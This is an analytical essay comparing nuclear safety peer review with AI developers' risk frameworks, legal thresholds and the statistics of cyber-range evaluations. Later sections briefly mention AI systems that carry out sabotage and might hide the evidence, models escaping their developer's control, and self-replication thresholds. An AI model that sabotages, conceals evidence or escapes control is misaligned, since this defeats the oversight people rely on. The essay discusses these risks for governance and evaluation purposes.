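One of the team's recommendations at Tihange 3, on temporary modifications, shows how a reviewer can use a standard that contains no number. Temporary modifications are changes that a plant intends to reverse, such as a bypass pipe, a jumper wire or a disabled interlock (interlocks block unsafe actions). Each may be harmless, but each makes the plant differ slightly more from its drawings, and operators have to remember the differences.

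The plant had 68 of them, up from 58 in 2020. It expected none to last longer than 18 months, but 27 had, and five dated from 2015. Nobody at the plant was responsible for keeping the number down.

The team judged this against paragraph 4.41 of the IAEA's requirements for operating plants, under which temporary modifications "shall be limited in time and number to minimize the cumulative safety significance". The paragraph sets no maximum number or age. Under a supporting guide, plants should set a time limit for each modification, justify any extension and review the list regularly. Plants choose the length of the limit themselves, and the 18 months was Tihange's own figure.

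The plant itself had set the time limit that the team used. If Tihange had allowed ten years instead, none of the 68 modifications would have been overdue, and a team that could hold the plant only to its own rules could have said little about their age. Reviewers could still have objected under the IAEA standard, because its paragraph on temporary modifications gives the purpose of the limit, and a ten-year "temporary" wire plainly doesn't serve that purpose. A detailed standard can therefore protect a review against an operator that sets itself easy targets, even if the standard contains no target of its own.

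The team wrote that the modifications burdened maintenance staff and operators and could affect safety. It made a recommendation on that basis, without stating how much the modifications added to the core damage frequency. In the same area, it praised the plant's handling of permanent modifications as a good practice.

The plant traced the problem partly to its own planned closure. With the reactor due to shut down in September 2025, staff had sometimes preferred a temporary fix to a permanent one. Belgium then decided to keep it running until 2035. Managers limited the number of temporary modifications on safety systems and began to assess the combined risk of all such changes at least every six months. The figures improved:

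| Temporary modifications at Tihange 3 | Spring 2023 | October 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Total | 68 | 35 |
| On safety systems | 11 | 5 |
| On safety systems for more than 18 months | 8 | 0 |

The follow-up team graded the issue as resolved. No IAEA standard establishes that 35 is few enough, so the team relied on the trend, the new procedures and the examples it saw on a plant tour.

### What the 95% figure counts

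Follow-up teams use three grades. "Issue resolved" means the plant has dealt with the root cause. "Satisfactory progress" means the reviewers are confident it will do so within a reasonable time, and "insufficient progress" means they are not. The 95% figure, which the IAEA drew from 35 follow-up missions between 2012 and 2018, combines the first two grades.

A plant can be graded as making satisfactory progress on a problem years before it fixes it. At Tihange 3, the team found that the training simulator, adapted from one for a neighbouring reactor, did not match the real control room. The joystick for raising the control rods, which regulate the nuclear reaction, worked in the opposite direction. The plant had a 200-page document listing the differences, and instructors had to explain the relevant ones before each session. In 2024 the follow-up team graded progress as satisfactory because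 the plant had set up a project team and drawn up a specification. The plant expects to install the new simulator in April 2028, five years after the finding.

Tihange 3 scored 100% on the IAEA's measure, with ten findings resolved and four in progress. The simulator and the turbine hall ladders count equally because each was part of a separate finding. The measure leaves out hazards that the team failed to notice and plants that did not invite the reviewers back. The IAEA had carried out 213 missions and 156 follow-ups by May 2022, although part of the gap comes from recent missions and from those before 1989, when follow-ups became standard.

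Fixing minor faults may do little to prevent a severe accident. To show that missions reduce risk, the IAEA would have to compare reviewed plants with similar ones that had no review, and severe accidents are too rare for such a comparison. The agency doesn't claim to have done this, and it says its missions do not attempt to evaluate a plant's overall safety performance.

### A treaty without technical benchmarks

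The Convention on Nuclear Safety applies peer review to whole countries. Governments wrote it in response to the 1986 Chernobyl disaster. By early 2015 it had 77 members, including every country with nuclear power plants except Iran, according to *A Failed Effort to Toughen Nuclear Safety Standards* (Hibbs, 2015).

Every three years, each member writes a report on how it manages nuclear safety. Other members read it, send questions and discuss the answers at a review meeting. If many members raise the same concern, the country may need to change its system. The process includes no plant visits, so reviewers depend much more than an OSART team does on what the country chooses to report.

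Members of the convention accept legal duties on subjects such as the independence of the regulator, the siting of plants and emergency preparedness. But the convention contains no wave heights, dose values or accident frequencies. Hibbs explains that the technical benchmarks are in the IAEA's safety standards, which are voluntary.

A government can therefore ask its neighbour whether a regulator is independent enough, and the neighbour can answer yes, with no agreed test to check that answer against. Members may still learn from the exchange. Hibbs thinks the convention may well have raised safety standards worldwide, but nobody can measure by how much.

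### Switzerland's amendment and the Vienna Declaration

After the Fukushima accident in 2011, Russia and Switzerland proposed making the IAEA's peer reviews and safety standards compulsory. China, India and the United States rejected the idea as an intrusion on their sovereignty. In December 2013 Switzerland proposed a narrower amendment to the convention's article on design and construction. It would have set an objective, for existing reactors as well as new ones, of avoiding releases that contaminate land for a long time.

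Supporters said the amendment matched the convention's purpose of holding members to a high level of safety. European governments, most of which backed it, had for years made owners upgrade old reactors. Opponents objected mainly to its effect on existing plants. The United States and other countries with older reactors argued that some reactors would have to close because modern safety features would cost too much or could not be fitted. American regulators preferred cheaper measures they considered effective. Critics also warned that some countries would refuse to take part in a stricter treaty, and a country outside the convention would not have to answer its neighbours' questions.

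Cost may explain much of the split. Hibbs points out that European owners had paid for their upgrades in highly regulated, monopolistic electricity markets, while American plants faced more competition. The companies behind the American AP1000 and the French EPR also each wanted to be sure that the new rules would not favour a rival's design. The AP1000 is designed to keep molten fuel inside the reactor vessel, whereas the EPR has a separate structure to catch it.

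The amendment needed a two-thirds majority and then approval by three-quarters of the members, or 58 of the 77, and it failed. In February 2015 a diplomatic conference adopted the non-binding Vienna Declaration on Nuclear Safety instead. Under the declaration, designers of new plants should aim to prevent accidents and, if one happens, to avoid early radioactive releases and any release large enough to require long-term protective measures. Owners of existing plants should assess them regularly and make any reasonably practicable improvements. Members also agreed to cover these principles in their national reports.

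France's regulator had supported the amendment and saw the outcome as a setback because the declaration "does not strengthen the legal obligations of the signatory states". That is true, but the amendment would not have given reviewers a number either. Members would still have had to decide what it required of a particular reactor, and they would probably have disagreed over what counts as a large or early release, as their regulators already do.

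The main difference is that a country that left an old reactor unimproved might have broken a treaty, whereas now it can only fall short of a declaration. Even a breach would have had limited effect, because the convention has no way to force members to comply.

### Performance indicators from the operators

After Chernobyl, the companies that run nuclear plants founded the World Association of Nuclear Operators (WANO), which organises its own peer reviews. WANO also collects performance indicators from its members, using common definitions, and these are the closest thing to a numerical comparison between plants. The indicators include unplanned automatic shutdowns, the availability of backup safety systems, the total radiation dose that a plant's workers receive, and the rate of industrial accidents.

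Common definitions let reviewers fairly compare plants that run for different lengths of time. WANO counts automatic shutdowns per 7,000 hours of reactor operation, which is about 80% of a year. A reactor with two shutdowns in 5,000 hours would score 2 × 7,000/5,000 = 2.8, while one with two shutdowns in 8,000 hours would score 1.75.

Unlike a core damage frequency, these figures count events that have happened, and an outsider can check them against the plant's records. But they are a much less direct measure of the risk of disaster. A plant may go years without an unplanned shutdown and still have its backup generators in a basement that floods. A lower score is also not always safer. Automatic shutdowns protect the plant, so an operator that made the shutdown system less sensitive to improve its score might increase the danger.

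Tihange 3 shows how a count can mislead. In 2023 the OSART team found that the plant's monthly presentations showed only 12 near misses and 24 unsafe situations, although staff had reported more. The plant then began to include reports from other sources. By 2024 it had considerably more dangerous situations on record, and the follow-up team treated this as an improvement because the plant was noticing more of its hazards. A ranking of plants by near misses would have placed Tihange lower because its count had become more complete.

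OSART teams receive a plant's safety indicators and recent dose statistics before they arrive, which can help them decide where to look. To make a finding, reviewers must still show which standard the plant fails to meet, so a poor score alone is not enough.

### The 2007 review of Japan's regulator

In June 2007 an IAEA team went to Tokyo to review the Nuclear and Industrial Safety Agency, which regulated Japan's nuclear power plants. The review was part of the Integrated Regulatory Review Service, a separate IAEA programme in which experts, many from other countries' regulators, examine matters such as a national regulator's legal powers, licensing, inspection and enforcement.

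The Japanese agency belonged to the economy ministry, which also promoted nuclear power. The team still judged the agency effectively independent of the part of the ministry responsible for energy policy, and suggested that the law could reflect this more clearly. It also recommended that Japan clarify how the agency's role differed from that of the Nuclear Safety Commission, a separate government body that wrote safety guides.

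Less than four years later, a tsunami much higher than the plant's defences flooded Fukushima Daiichi. The IAEA team had reviewed a regulator rather than a site, so it had not been asked to estimate how high a tsunami might reach on that coast. Its review had more to do with whether the regulator made operators revisit old estimates of such hazards, because checking safety assessments is part of a regulator's job.

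The team's scope included regulatory independence, and its judgement on that now looks wrong. In 2012 a Japanese parliamentary commission that investigated the accident blamed it partly on collusion between the government, the regulators and the plant's owner. Hibbs also concludes that Japan appears not to have met its duties under the convention before the accident, especially on regulatory independence and safe siting. In its 2010 national report, Japan had asserted that it "has ensured implementation" of the convention.

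Both kinds of review thus had a chance to notice that the regulator was too close to the industry. The IAEA team had written standards on independence to work from, so a lack of standards does not explain what happened. Laws and organisation charts are easier to inspect in a short visit than private dealings between a regulator and a company, and reviewers who come by invitation have little power to investigate.

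An agreed accident frequency would probably not have helped much. Many models of the time left out floods and earthquakes, so a plant with a weak sea wall could have met a strict target on paper. A reviewer who knew the site would have helped more by asking what would still work if a wave came over the wall.

### Where reviewers need numbers

Nuclear reviewers need numbers for things that nobody can judge by looking. A worker cannot feel a dose of 15 mSv, so a reviewer checking radiation protection needs a dosimeter reading and a limit to compare it with. Numbers also help reviewers follow a trend, as with the modifications at Tihange. To compare one plant with another, they need common definitions as well.

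For training, maintenance and most of the other standard review areas, detailed shared standards matter more than shared accident targets. The reviewers at Tihange 3 came from eight countries whose regulators may set different accident targets or none, but they could all check whether the plant limited its temporary modifications and whether its simulator matched the control room. If the standard had only required "a high level of safety", each reviewer would have had to apply their own country's rules.

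The reviewers also shared a technical understanding of accidents. They knew what control rods do and why it is dangerous for an operator to learn to move them the wrong way. Without that knowledge, they could have noticed that the joystick was different but not explained why it mattered. Reactor accidents have repeatedly exposed gaps in this knowledge. The IAEA created the OSART programme soon after the Three Mile Island accident of 1979, and it gave accident management and safety culture more attention after Fukushima.

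Reviewers of AI developers could fairly easily adopt similar process standards, such as a time limit on every exception to a safeguard. They would find it harder to judge which exceptions are dangerous, because experts do not yet agree on how a failure inside an AI company would lead to serious harm outside it.

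## How AI developers and laws define dangerous capability

AI developers' safety frameworks cover different dangers, assume different attackers and call for different responses when a model becomes dangerous. Laws have their own definitions, based on deaths, property damage or the computing power used in training. Careful drafting could remove some of these differences, but others reflect disagreement about which hazards exist and how much risk is acceptable.

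### Three frameworks compared

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) took effect on 8 July 2026 and was the ninth version since September 2023. A July 2026 comparison by Anterola and colleagues used the April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and the September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework. OpenAI's framework has two levels, High and Critical. The table paraphrases the main thresholds and quotes a few phrases.

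| Risk | Anthropic | Google DeepMind | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber | No threshold | Enough uplift for "additional expected harm at severe scale" | High: automates attacks on "reasonably hardened targets", or the discovery and use of vulnerabilities. Critical: does this against many well-defended systems "without human intervention", or devises new kinds of attack from a general goal |
| Biological and chemical | Significantly helps people with "basic technical backgrounds" to produce known types of weapon. A separate threshold covers novel weapons | Uplift to people with low to medium resources that adds severe expected harm | High: gives novices meaningful help with known threats. Critical: helps experts to create new ones, or completes the work without people |
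| Automated AI research | Replaces all of the company's researchers at competitive cost, or doubles the pace of AI progress | Substantially speeds up AI progress, or replaces any Google team that works on improving AI | High: equals a capable engineering assistant for every researcher. Critical: fully automates AI research |

In China, Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI, a Beijing AI safety organisation, published a comparable document in 2025, the Frontier AI Risk Management Framework. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) lists it among independent proposals, so it is closer to a model policy than to one company's promise. The framework sets "yellow lines", which give early warning, and "red lines", which mark intolerable risk. It calls for stronger safeguards and controlled release when a model crosses a yellow line, and for developers to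 suspend the model's development or release when it crosses a red line.

This resembles OpenAI's two levels, since OpenAI's framework also calls for a halt at Critical until the company has specified adequate safeguards. But the Chinese framework covers more hazards. Besides the three in the table, it includes persuasion, deception, self-replication and collusion between AI systems.

### Ability and added harm

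OpenAI's cyber thresholds describe what a model can do, whereas Google DeepMind's threshold depends on how much harm the model would add. A model that can carry out a complete ransomware attack on a fairly well-defended company would meet OpenAI's High level. To apply Google DeepMind's threshold, someone would also have to estimate how many more attacks would succeed and how much damage they would do. If criminals can already hire a gang to do the same for a similar price, the model may add very little harm.

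Anterola and colleagues conclude that a model could reach OpenAI's High level without triggering Google DeepMind's threshold, though they think both describe roughly the same danger, which is substantial help with large attacks on defended targets. So the companies may well share a worry but need different evidence to act on it. A reviewer could check OpenAI's decision largely from test results, but checking Google DeepMind's would also require forecasting how criminals will behave. Two reviewers with the same test results could easily disagree about that forecast.

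Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, examined twelve developers' frameworks and found that thresholds often use words such as "severe" without any measurable condition. One company might call $100 million of damage severe while another reserves the word for $10 billion, and both could honestly report that they had followed their policies.

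### Baselines and assumed users

Uplift is measured against a baseline, so it changes with the baseline chosen. In a hypothetical test, novices try to break into a practice computer network. 2% succeed with the tools of 2021, 4% with the best AI models of 2023, 8% with the developer's previous model, and 10% with its new model. The new model's success rate is therefore 5 times the rate with 2021 tools, 2.5 times the rate with the 2023 models, and 1.25 times the rate with the previous model. A company that wanted a reassuring result could choose the last comparison.

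The frameworks use different baselines. OpenAI compares a model's biological and chemical help to novices with that of the tools available in 2021. For novel weapons, Anthropic suggests comparing against a world with only the best AI models of 2023. Google DeepMind's baseline for its cyber threshold is a world without generative AI. Anterola and colleagues found no stated baseline in OpenAI's cyber thresholds.

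A fixed baseline keeps comparisons consistent as models improve, but it becomes harder to reproduce over time. By 2026, even an ordinary web search may return answers written by AI, and volunteers have had years to learn from chatbots. Researchers who want a 2021 baseline must recreate conditions that no longer exist or rely on old results.

The developers also assume different users. OpenAI defines a novice as someone with a basic relevant technical background, which is close to Anthropic's example of someone with an undergraduate science degree. Google DeepMind instead describes users by their resources, so two experienced scientists with no money would count as low-resourced under its wording, even though they are not novices.

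Anthropic's threshold for novel weapons concerns a much stronger group, such as a team with millions of dollars and recent PhDs from leading programmes. To meet it, a model must be able to replace a specialist whose expertise perhaps only a few hundred people share. The threshold depends on what the model adds to a capable team, so a study of novices would provide little evidence of whether a model meets it.

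### How much faster is too fast

Developers watch for automated AI research because it could bring every other dangerous capability sooner. A model crosses Anthropic's threshold if it could replace all the company's research scientists and engineers at a cost within a factor of five. The threshold is also crossed if AI progress doubles in speed and automation is plausibly a substantial cause.

The speed of progress has doubled when developers make two years' worth of progress in one. In Anthropic's example, developers normally use 3 times as much computing power each year and make their methods 3 times as efficient, which together make a ninefold improvement. Two such years multiply to an 81-fold improvement, so doubled speed means achieving that in one year. Someone who doubled the nine would use 18 as the threshold and conclude far too early that progress had doubled in speed.

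One of OpenAI's tests for its Critical threshold is whether a new generation of models arrives in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, for several months running. Progress at three times its normal speed would pass Anthropic's threshold, if automation were a plausible cause, but fall short of OpenAI's. It would also seem to count as a substantial acceleration under Google DeepMind's wording, which includes no number. Anterola and colleagues believe that a single measure of the rate of progress could still cover all three companies' thresholds.

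Anthropic revised its own version in July 2026 to address a case in which AI tools make researchers three times as productive while good ideas become harder to find. Anthropic decided that this would not count as a dramatic acceleration, because overall progress might simply continue at its old speed. That is reasonable if the danger is runaway progress, but a reviewer might worry more about a company that can no longer do its research without AI. In this example, the company could become highly dependent on AI long before a model could replace every researcher. Anthropic concedes that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize".

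### Hazards on one list and missing from another

The clearest omission from Anthropic's current thresholds is cyber, but one of them covers AI systems themselves as a threat. It applies when people rely heavily on systems that have access to sensitive assets and could plausibly carry out sabotage that leads to catastrophe later. Google DeepMind has a threshold for harmful manipulation, in which a model changes people's beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes settings. OpenAI removed persuasion from its tracked categories in April 2025. Google DeepMind's weapons category also includes radiological and nuclear weapons, which Anthropic's and OpenAI's current thresholds don't cover.

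A developer that leaves a hazard off its list may still have considered it. The company may think the hazard is unlikely, may not know how to measure it, or may deal with it in another document. Anthropic writes that its policy is not meant to be comprehensive and that its usage rules address other concerns. Stelling and colleagues found that most developers promise very little about looking for hazards nobody has listed yet, which is a more serious gap. A reviewer who only compared the lists would miss this gap, because companies with matching lists could all have overlooked the same hazard.

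### What developers promise to do

Developers with similar thresholds may still make different promises about what they will do when a model reaches one. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research organisation GovAI, explains that Anthropic's first policy required it to pause development and release if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before a model reached the next level. The 2026 rewrite separates what Anthropic plans to do itself from what it recommends for the whole industry. Anthropic does not promise to follow the industry recommendations on its own, because it fears that careful companies would fall behind while careless ones set the pace.

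Anthropic promises to delay development and release as needed if it has, or is about to have, a model that crosses the AI research threshold, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon match it. The delay would last until Anthropic has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or no longer believes it has a significant lead. The same model could therefore be delayed one year but not another, depending on Anthropic's competitors.

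The AI research threshold also affects what outsiders can see. Anthropic publishes regular risk reports. If a report covers a model past this threshold and the public version leaves out important information, the company must show a nearly complete version to at least one outside reviewer. Below the threshold, Anthropic may still invite outside review, and the trust that helps oversee the company can demand it. But Anthropic decides whether a model has crossed the threshold, so outside reviewers may become involved only after the decision they would most want to check.

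Developers can also act without referring to a particular threshold. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that in late 2026 Anthropic postponed training its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and safeguards. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said no incident had prompted the delay. A few weeks earlier, the Swedish news site Techkoll had relayed a Financial Times report that Anthropic had activated part of its policy (*Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen*, 2026). This second-hand account is weak evidence about the policy, and it does not show that the activation caused the delay.

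### Deaths, dollars and computing power

Governments have also written definitions. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act apply to the most advanced models. The European Union's AI Act covers AI much more broadly and has special rules for the most capable general-purpose models.

| Law | Harm | Computing power used in training |
|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | More than 50 people dead or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident | More than 10²⁶ operations |
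| New York RAISE Act | The same casualty and damage figures | More than 10²⁶ operations |
| EU AI Act | Significant effects on health, safety, security, rights or society that can spread widely. No number of deaths or amount of damage | More than 10²⁵ operations |

New York's legislature originally set the threshold for a catastrophe at 100 casualties, and later amendments lowered it to 51 to match California's. The change made it easier to comply with both laws, but there was no scientific reason to choose 51 over 100.

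Besides the casualty figure, California's definition requires a frontier model to have contributed in one of several ways. The model must have given expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, escaped the control of its developer or user, or acted without meaningful human oversight to carry out a cyberattack or commit what would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if done by a person. An attack in which a hacker closely supervised the model throughout might therefore fall outside the cyber part of the definition, even though the same model could meet OpenAI's High threshold.

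The "single incident" condition leaves out harm spread across many incidents. If criminals used a model to cheat 10 million people out of $200 each, they would steal $2 billion, but possibly in 10 million separate incidents. An estimate of total annual harm would include all of it. Yet an attack that seriously injured 51 people would exceed California's figure of 50, while falling far short of Anthropic's example for novel weapons, an event at least as bad as COVID-19. That pandemic caused more than 7 million reported deaths, about 140,000 times California's figure.

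Anthropic says it uses "catastrophic risk" in its plain meaning and handles legal definitions in separate compliance documents. A reviewer who read only its main policy could wrongly conclude that the company had no rules for autonomous cyberattacks, which California's law requires it to consider. Reading only the compliance documents would also mislead, because the main policy contains thresholds that no statute requires.

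Computing power measures something else again. A common rule of thumb multiplies the number of parameters in a model by the number of tokens, or pieces of text, in its training data, and then by 6. (Parameters are the adjustable values that a model learns.) For a model with 100 billion parameters and 20 trillion tokens, the estimate is:

6 × 100 billion × 20 trillion = 1.2 × 10²⁵ operations

This model is just above the European figure and about one-eighth of the American one. In Europe, the law presumes that it has high-impact capabilities and may pose systemic risk, although the developer can argue otherwise. The European Commission can also designate a smaller model as one with systemic risk. In California, this model would not count as a frontier model.

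Computing power is a useful measure because a developer can estimate it before training begins, when no one can yet test the model. But computing power alone is a poor indicator of danger. Better training methods can give a small new model the abilities of a large old one, and two models of equal size may have learned very different things. In *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025) call computing-power thresholds imperfect but often necessary, and advise governments to be ready to replace the measure as well as update the number. Computing power works best as a rule for deciding which developers to examine, since it cannot predict what an examination will find.

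The laws also leave much of the method unspecified. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) points out that the EU's code of practice for AI developers calls for "state of the art" methods of modelling risk without defining them, and that experts have not agreed on which methods qualify. The code does name the risks that developers must consider: weapons of mass destruction, cyberattack, loss of control and harmful manipulation. A company that leaves manipulation out of its own thresholds may still have to assess it under the code.

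California can fine a large developer up to $1 million for breaking its own framework. This gives the framework's wording legal force, but it may also encourage developers to keep that wording vague. It would be much harder to prove that a developer broke a promise to act on "severe" risk than a promise to act when novices became twice as likely to succeed. Stelling and colleagues add that it remains unclear what would count as a violation.

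### April 2026

Two models that appeared in the same month show how misleading the labels can be. OpenAI treated GPT-5.5 as High in cyber, so its framework required safeguards before release. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview did better than GPT-5.5 on a cyber range, a practice network where models can attempt attacks without harming anyone. But Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.1* (2026), in effect since 2 April, had no cyber threshold.

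Mythos Preview had no cyber rating under Anthropic's policy, but Anthropic still did not release it to the general public. It gave access to selected organisations that could use the model to find and repair weaknesses in important software. OpenAI rated GPT-5.5 High for cyber capability and released it to ChatGPT customers with safeguards against misuse. Mythos Preview therefore reached fewer people than GPT-5.5, although it did better on the range.

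Anyone who compared only the official ratings would have misjudged both the abilities and the precautions. Still, the episode suggests that a company can recognise a danger without a formal threshold. The company had continued to test for cyber abilities after dropping the category, and Anthropic (2026) had clarified that month that it could pause development or take similar measures whenever it thought them appropriate.

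But a developer can be free to restrict a model without being required to. Reviewers could have recorded and praised Anthropic's decision to limit access to Mythos Preview. If Anthropic had opened the model to everyone a month later, they could not have cited a cyber threshold that it had ignored. The team at Tihange 3 was in a better position with the 68 temporary modifications there, because the plant had its own time limit, supported by a written IAEA standard.

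Even with a formal threshold, Anthropic would still have had to decide whether a good result on a practice network meant that the model could defeat real defenders, and whether restricted access was enough. OpenAI had to answer similar questions about GPT-5.5, but unlike Anthropic, it had committed in advance to treating the answers as a reason for particular safeguards.

### A Critical model with no counterpart

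In September 2026 OpenAI designated GPT-6 Astra its first model at the Critical level in cyber. *Path to Astra*, a post by the company, discusses the designation. OpenAI planned to limit the full cyber abilities to a small group of testers, and the public version refuses advanced cyber requests.

Neither Google DeepMind nor Anthropic had an equivalent level in the versions that Anterola and colleagues compared, and Anthropic's July update did not add one. Google DeepMind's single cyber threshold covers anything from a model that only just adds severe harm to one that could attack well-defended systems by itself. A Google model as capable as Astra would therefore get the same label as a much weaker model that had also crossed the threshold.

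The Critical label therefore shows that Astra passed a demanding test that OpenAI set, but not that Astra is more dangerous than every model from another company, because the other companies have no such label. To compare models, reviewers would have to ask whether each one can find serious flaws in well-defended systems or plan an attack when given only a general goal. They would also need comparable tests. Whether different evaluators get the same result is a separate problem.

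### Which disagreements are real

Better definitions could settle some of these disputes. OpenAI's "novice" and Anthropic's person with a basic technical background may be nearly the same, and the two companies could agree on a description without changing their views on biological risk. They could also publish the year and tools they use as a baseline. Ziosi and colleagues distinguish problems that arise because experts lack a consensus from problems that persist because developers have not applied what is already agreed. Unclear descriptions of users and baselines seem to be mostly the second kind.

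Other disputes, such as whether to set a threshold for manipulation, would remain even if the definitions were perfectly worded. A developer that thinks chatbots can shift the beliefs of large populations has reason to set one, while a developer that thinks most people resist such attempts, or that ordinary usage rules are enough, may not. These developers disagree about how people behave, and studies could narrow that disagreement.

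Sabotage by AI systems is harder to study because a system capable of it might also hide the evidence. Jackson and colleagues note that nuclear and aerospace engineers can usually specify how a system might fail. General-purpose AI can fail in ways nobody has listed, and existing lists of AI risks are long and overlapping. Bommasani and colleagues report that experts disagree on how probable the severe harms are. A reviewer cannot resolve this disagreement by asking developers to use the same terms.

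Even developers who agree on the facts might disagree about whether to release a model, and no test of the model will show which of them is right. Suppose two developers both estimate that releasing a model creates a 1 in 10,000 chance each year of an attack that kills 50 people, or an average of 0.005 deaths a year. One developer releases it because they expect it to save many more lives through medical research. The other refuses because the people at risk never agreed to the trade.

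Anthropic and OpenAI both take account of what other developers do. Anthropic allows an argument based on marginal risk, namely that its model adds relatively little to the danger other companies' models already create. If this argument plays a major role in a decision to proceed, the company's board and oversight trust must approve the risk report. The argument may be correct for each company separately, but if five companies all use it, their small contributions can add up to a large danger. Stelling and colleagues warn that measuring risk against competitors could weaken standards across the industry.

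### Whether variety is useful

There is a good case for letting developers set different thresholds while knowledge is poor. A common threshold based on a wrong theory would leave every company prone to missing the same dangers. If developers use different theories, one may notice a danger that the others missed. Ziosi and colleagues acknowledge that some disagreements in this field are productive and that different approaches can each have advantages.

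Anthropic's first policy, from 2023, treated a model's ability to copy itself and survive on its own as a reason for stronger safeguards. In 2024 the company decided that the level of ability it had first chosen did not justify those safeguards, and that reaching it should prompt further investigation instead. It also stopped relying on tests fixed in advance, because they might miss new risks or indicate danger too early. If governments had written the 2023 threshold into an international agreement, correcting it might have taken years.

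By February 2026 Anthropic was finding it increasingly difficult to rule out that a model had crossed one of its AI research thresholds, and said the judgement was more subjective than it would like. A shared number would not have removed that difficulty and might have made an uncertain judgement look more exact than it was.

People can learn from developers' different definitions of dangerous capability only if they can compare the results. A gardener who tries five fertilisers on five different crops will not learn which fertiliser is best. When the definitions differ in the user, the baseline and the kind of threshold all at once, nobody can tell which choice gave the better warning. Catastrophes are also too rare to show which company had the right threshold.

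Frequent changes make it harder to compare even one company's reports over time. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) lists new thresholds for AI research and novel weapons among the changes since the previous report. If a model was below the threshold in both reports, a reader needs to check whether the threshold moved, and Anthropic's list of changes helps with this. Stelling and colleagues found that some developers had weakened their commitments over time without a clear justification. They also found that when companies do not explain their changes, outsiders struggle to tell whether a company has weakened its commitments or revised them because of what it learned.

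It seems worth keeping a variety of thresholds for now, especially where experts disagree about the hazard. Variety in unstated assumptions is much less useful. A developer can keep a threshold that nobody else uses and still publish what kind of attacker it assumes, what tools that attacker would have without the AI, and why it changed the threshold.

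## Whether two evaluators measuring the same AI model get the same result

Suppose every developer agreed to add safeguards once a model could take over a practice company network in half of its attempts. Two competent evaluators could still test the same model and disagree about whether it had reached that threshold. One might give the model better software or more computing time, or count a partial success that the other rejects. Even with identical methods, their results could differ substantially by chance if each ran only a few attempts. Evaluators therefore need to agree on a test as well as a threshold. So far, government institutes have written joint guidance only for the simpler kinds of test.

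### From a task to a score

The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) uses a practice network named "The Last Ones" to test whether models can carry out a long cyberattack by themselves. The attack has 32 steps, and the institute estimates that a human expert would need 20 hours to finish it. Evaluators have to make a series of choices to turn a model's performance into a score.

Differences between evaluators' results start with the tasks. UK AISI has a second cyber range, "Cooling Tower", which simulates an attack on industrial equipment. An early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview could not complete it. UK AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that the model got stuck in the range's ordinary computing sections, so the result doesn't show how well it would handle the industrial ones.

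Evaluators also need software around the model, because a language model by itself only produces text. This software, called a scaffold or harness, carries out the model's commands and returns the results. It also controls how much of its earlier work the model can still access, so a poor harness can make a good model appear forgetful.

Evaluators then limit the computing a model may use on each attempt, usually by counting tokens, and decide how many attempts to allow. One attempt is not enough, because the same model can succeed once and fail the next time. Its answers vary even with its randomness setting at zero, according to *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), guidance from NAAIMES, an international network of government AI institutes.

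The scoring rule can affect the result as much as the model does. Suppose a model succeeds on 20% of its attempts at every task, and the evaluators let it try each task five times. Its average score is 20%. If they count a task as solved when at least one attempt succeeds, its score is 1 − 0.8⁵, or 67%. If they require at least three successes, its score is 6%. All three figures are correct, but the 67% is more relevant to an attacker who can keep trying, and the 6% to a hospital that needs a dependable assistant.

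Reviewers then have to infer from the score what the model could do outside the test, and two reviewers who accept the same score could still disagree about this. The Last Ones has no active defenders and does not penalize a model for setting off alarms. UK AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended networks once it had access to them, but could not say whether it would succeed against well-defended ones.

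### Two, three or six out of ten

In April 2026 UK AISI reported that Mythos Preview was the first model to complete The Last Ones, a 32-step cyber range, which it did in 3 of 10 attempts. It finished 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for Claude Opus 4.6, the next best model. The institute later received a newer version of Mythos Preview, which completed The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts and Cooling Tower in 3 of 10, according to UK AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* Both versions had the same name, so Mythos Preview's result on The Last Ones could be given as either 3 of 10 or 6 of 10.

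Sources also differ on OpenAI's GPT-5.5. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* put UK AISI's first result at 2 of 10, whereas the institute itself gave 3 of 10 in May without explaining the difference. It may have repeated the test, corrected the count or tested a newer version of the model.

The last column of the table gives a 95% confidence interval for each result, roughly the range of true success rates that could plausibly have produced that result. The calculation assumes the attempts are independent.

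| Model | Completed The Last Ones | Plausible true success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0 of 10 | 0% to 31% |
| Claude Mythos Preview, first version | 3 of 10 | 7% to 65% |
| Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | 6 of 10 | 26% to 88% |
| GPT-5.5, as first reported | 2 of 10 | 3% to 56% |
| GPT-5.5, as reported in May | 3 of 10 | 7% to 65% |

Opus 4.6 never finished the range, but that is weak evidence that it can't. A model that succeeds 5% of the time fails 95% of the time, so its chance of failing ten times in a row is:

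0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.60

This model would fail all ten attempts, and so look incapable, about 60% of the time. Evaluators would need 59 attempts to have a 95% chance of seeing it succeed at least once. An attacker may also be able to try 59 times, although on a real network the early failures might alert the defenders.

Telling two models apart is just as hard. If two equally capable models make ten attempts each and succeed nine times in total, chance alone would split the successes 3 and 6 or more unevenly about 37% of the time. Evaluators would need more than 40 attempts with each model to have an 80% chance of detecting a real difference between success rates of 30% and 60%.

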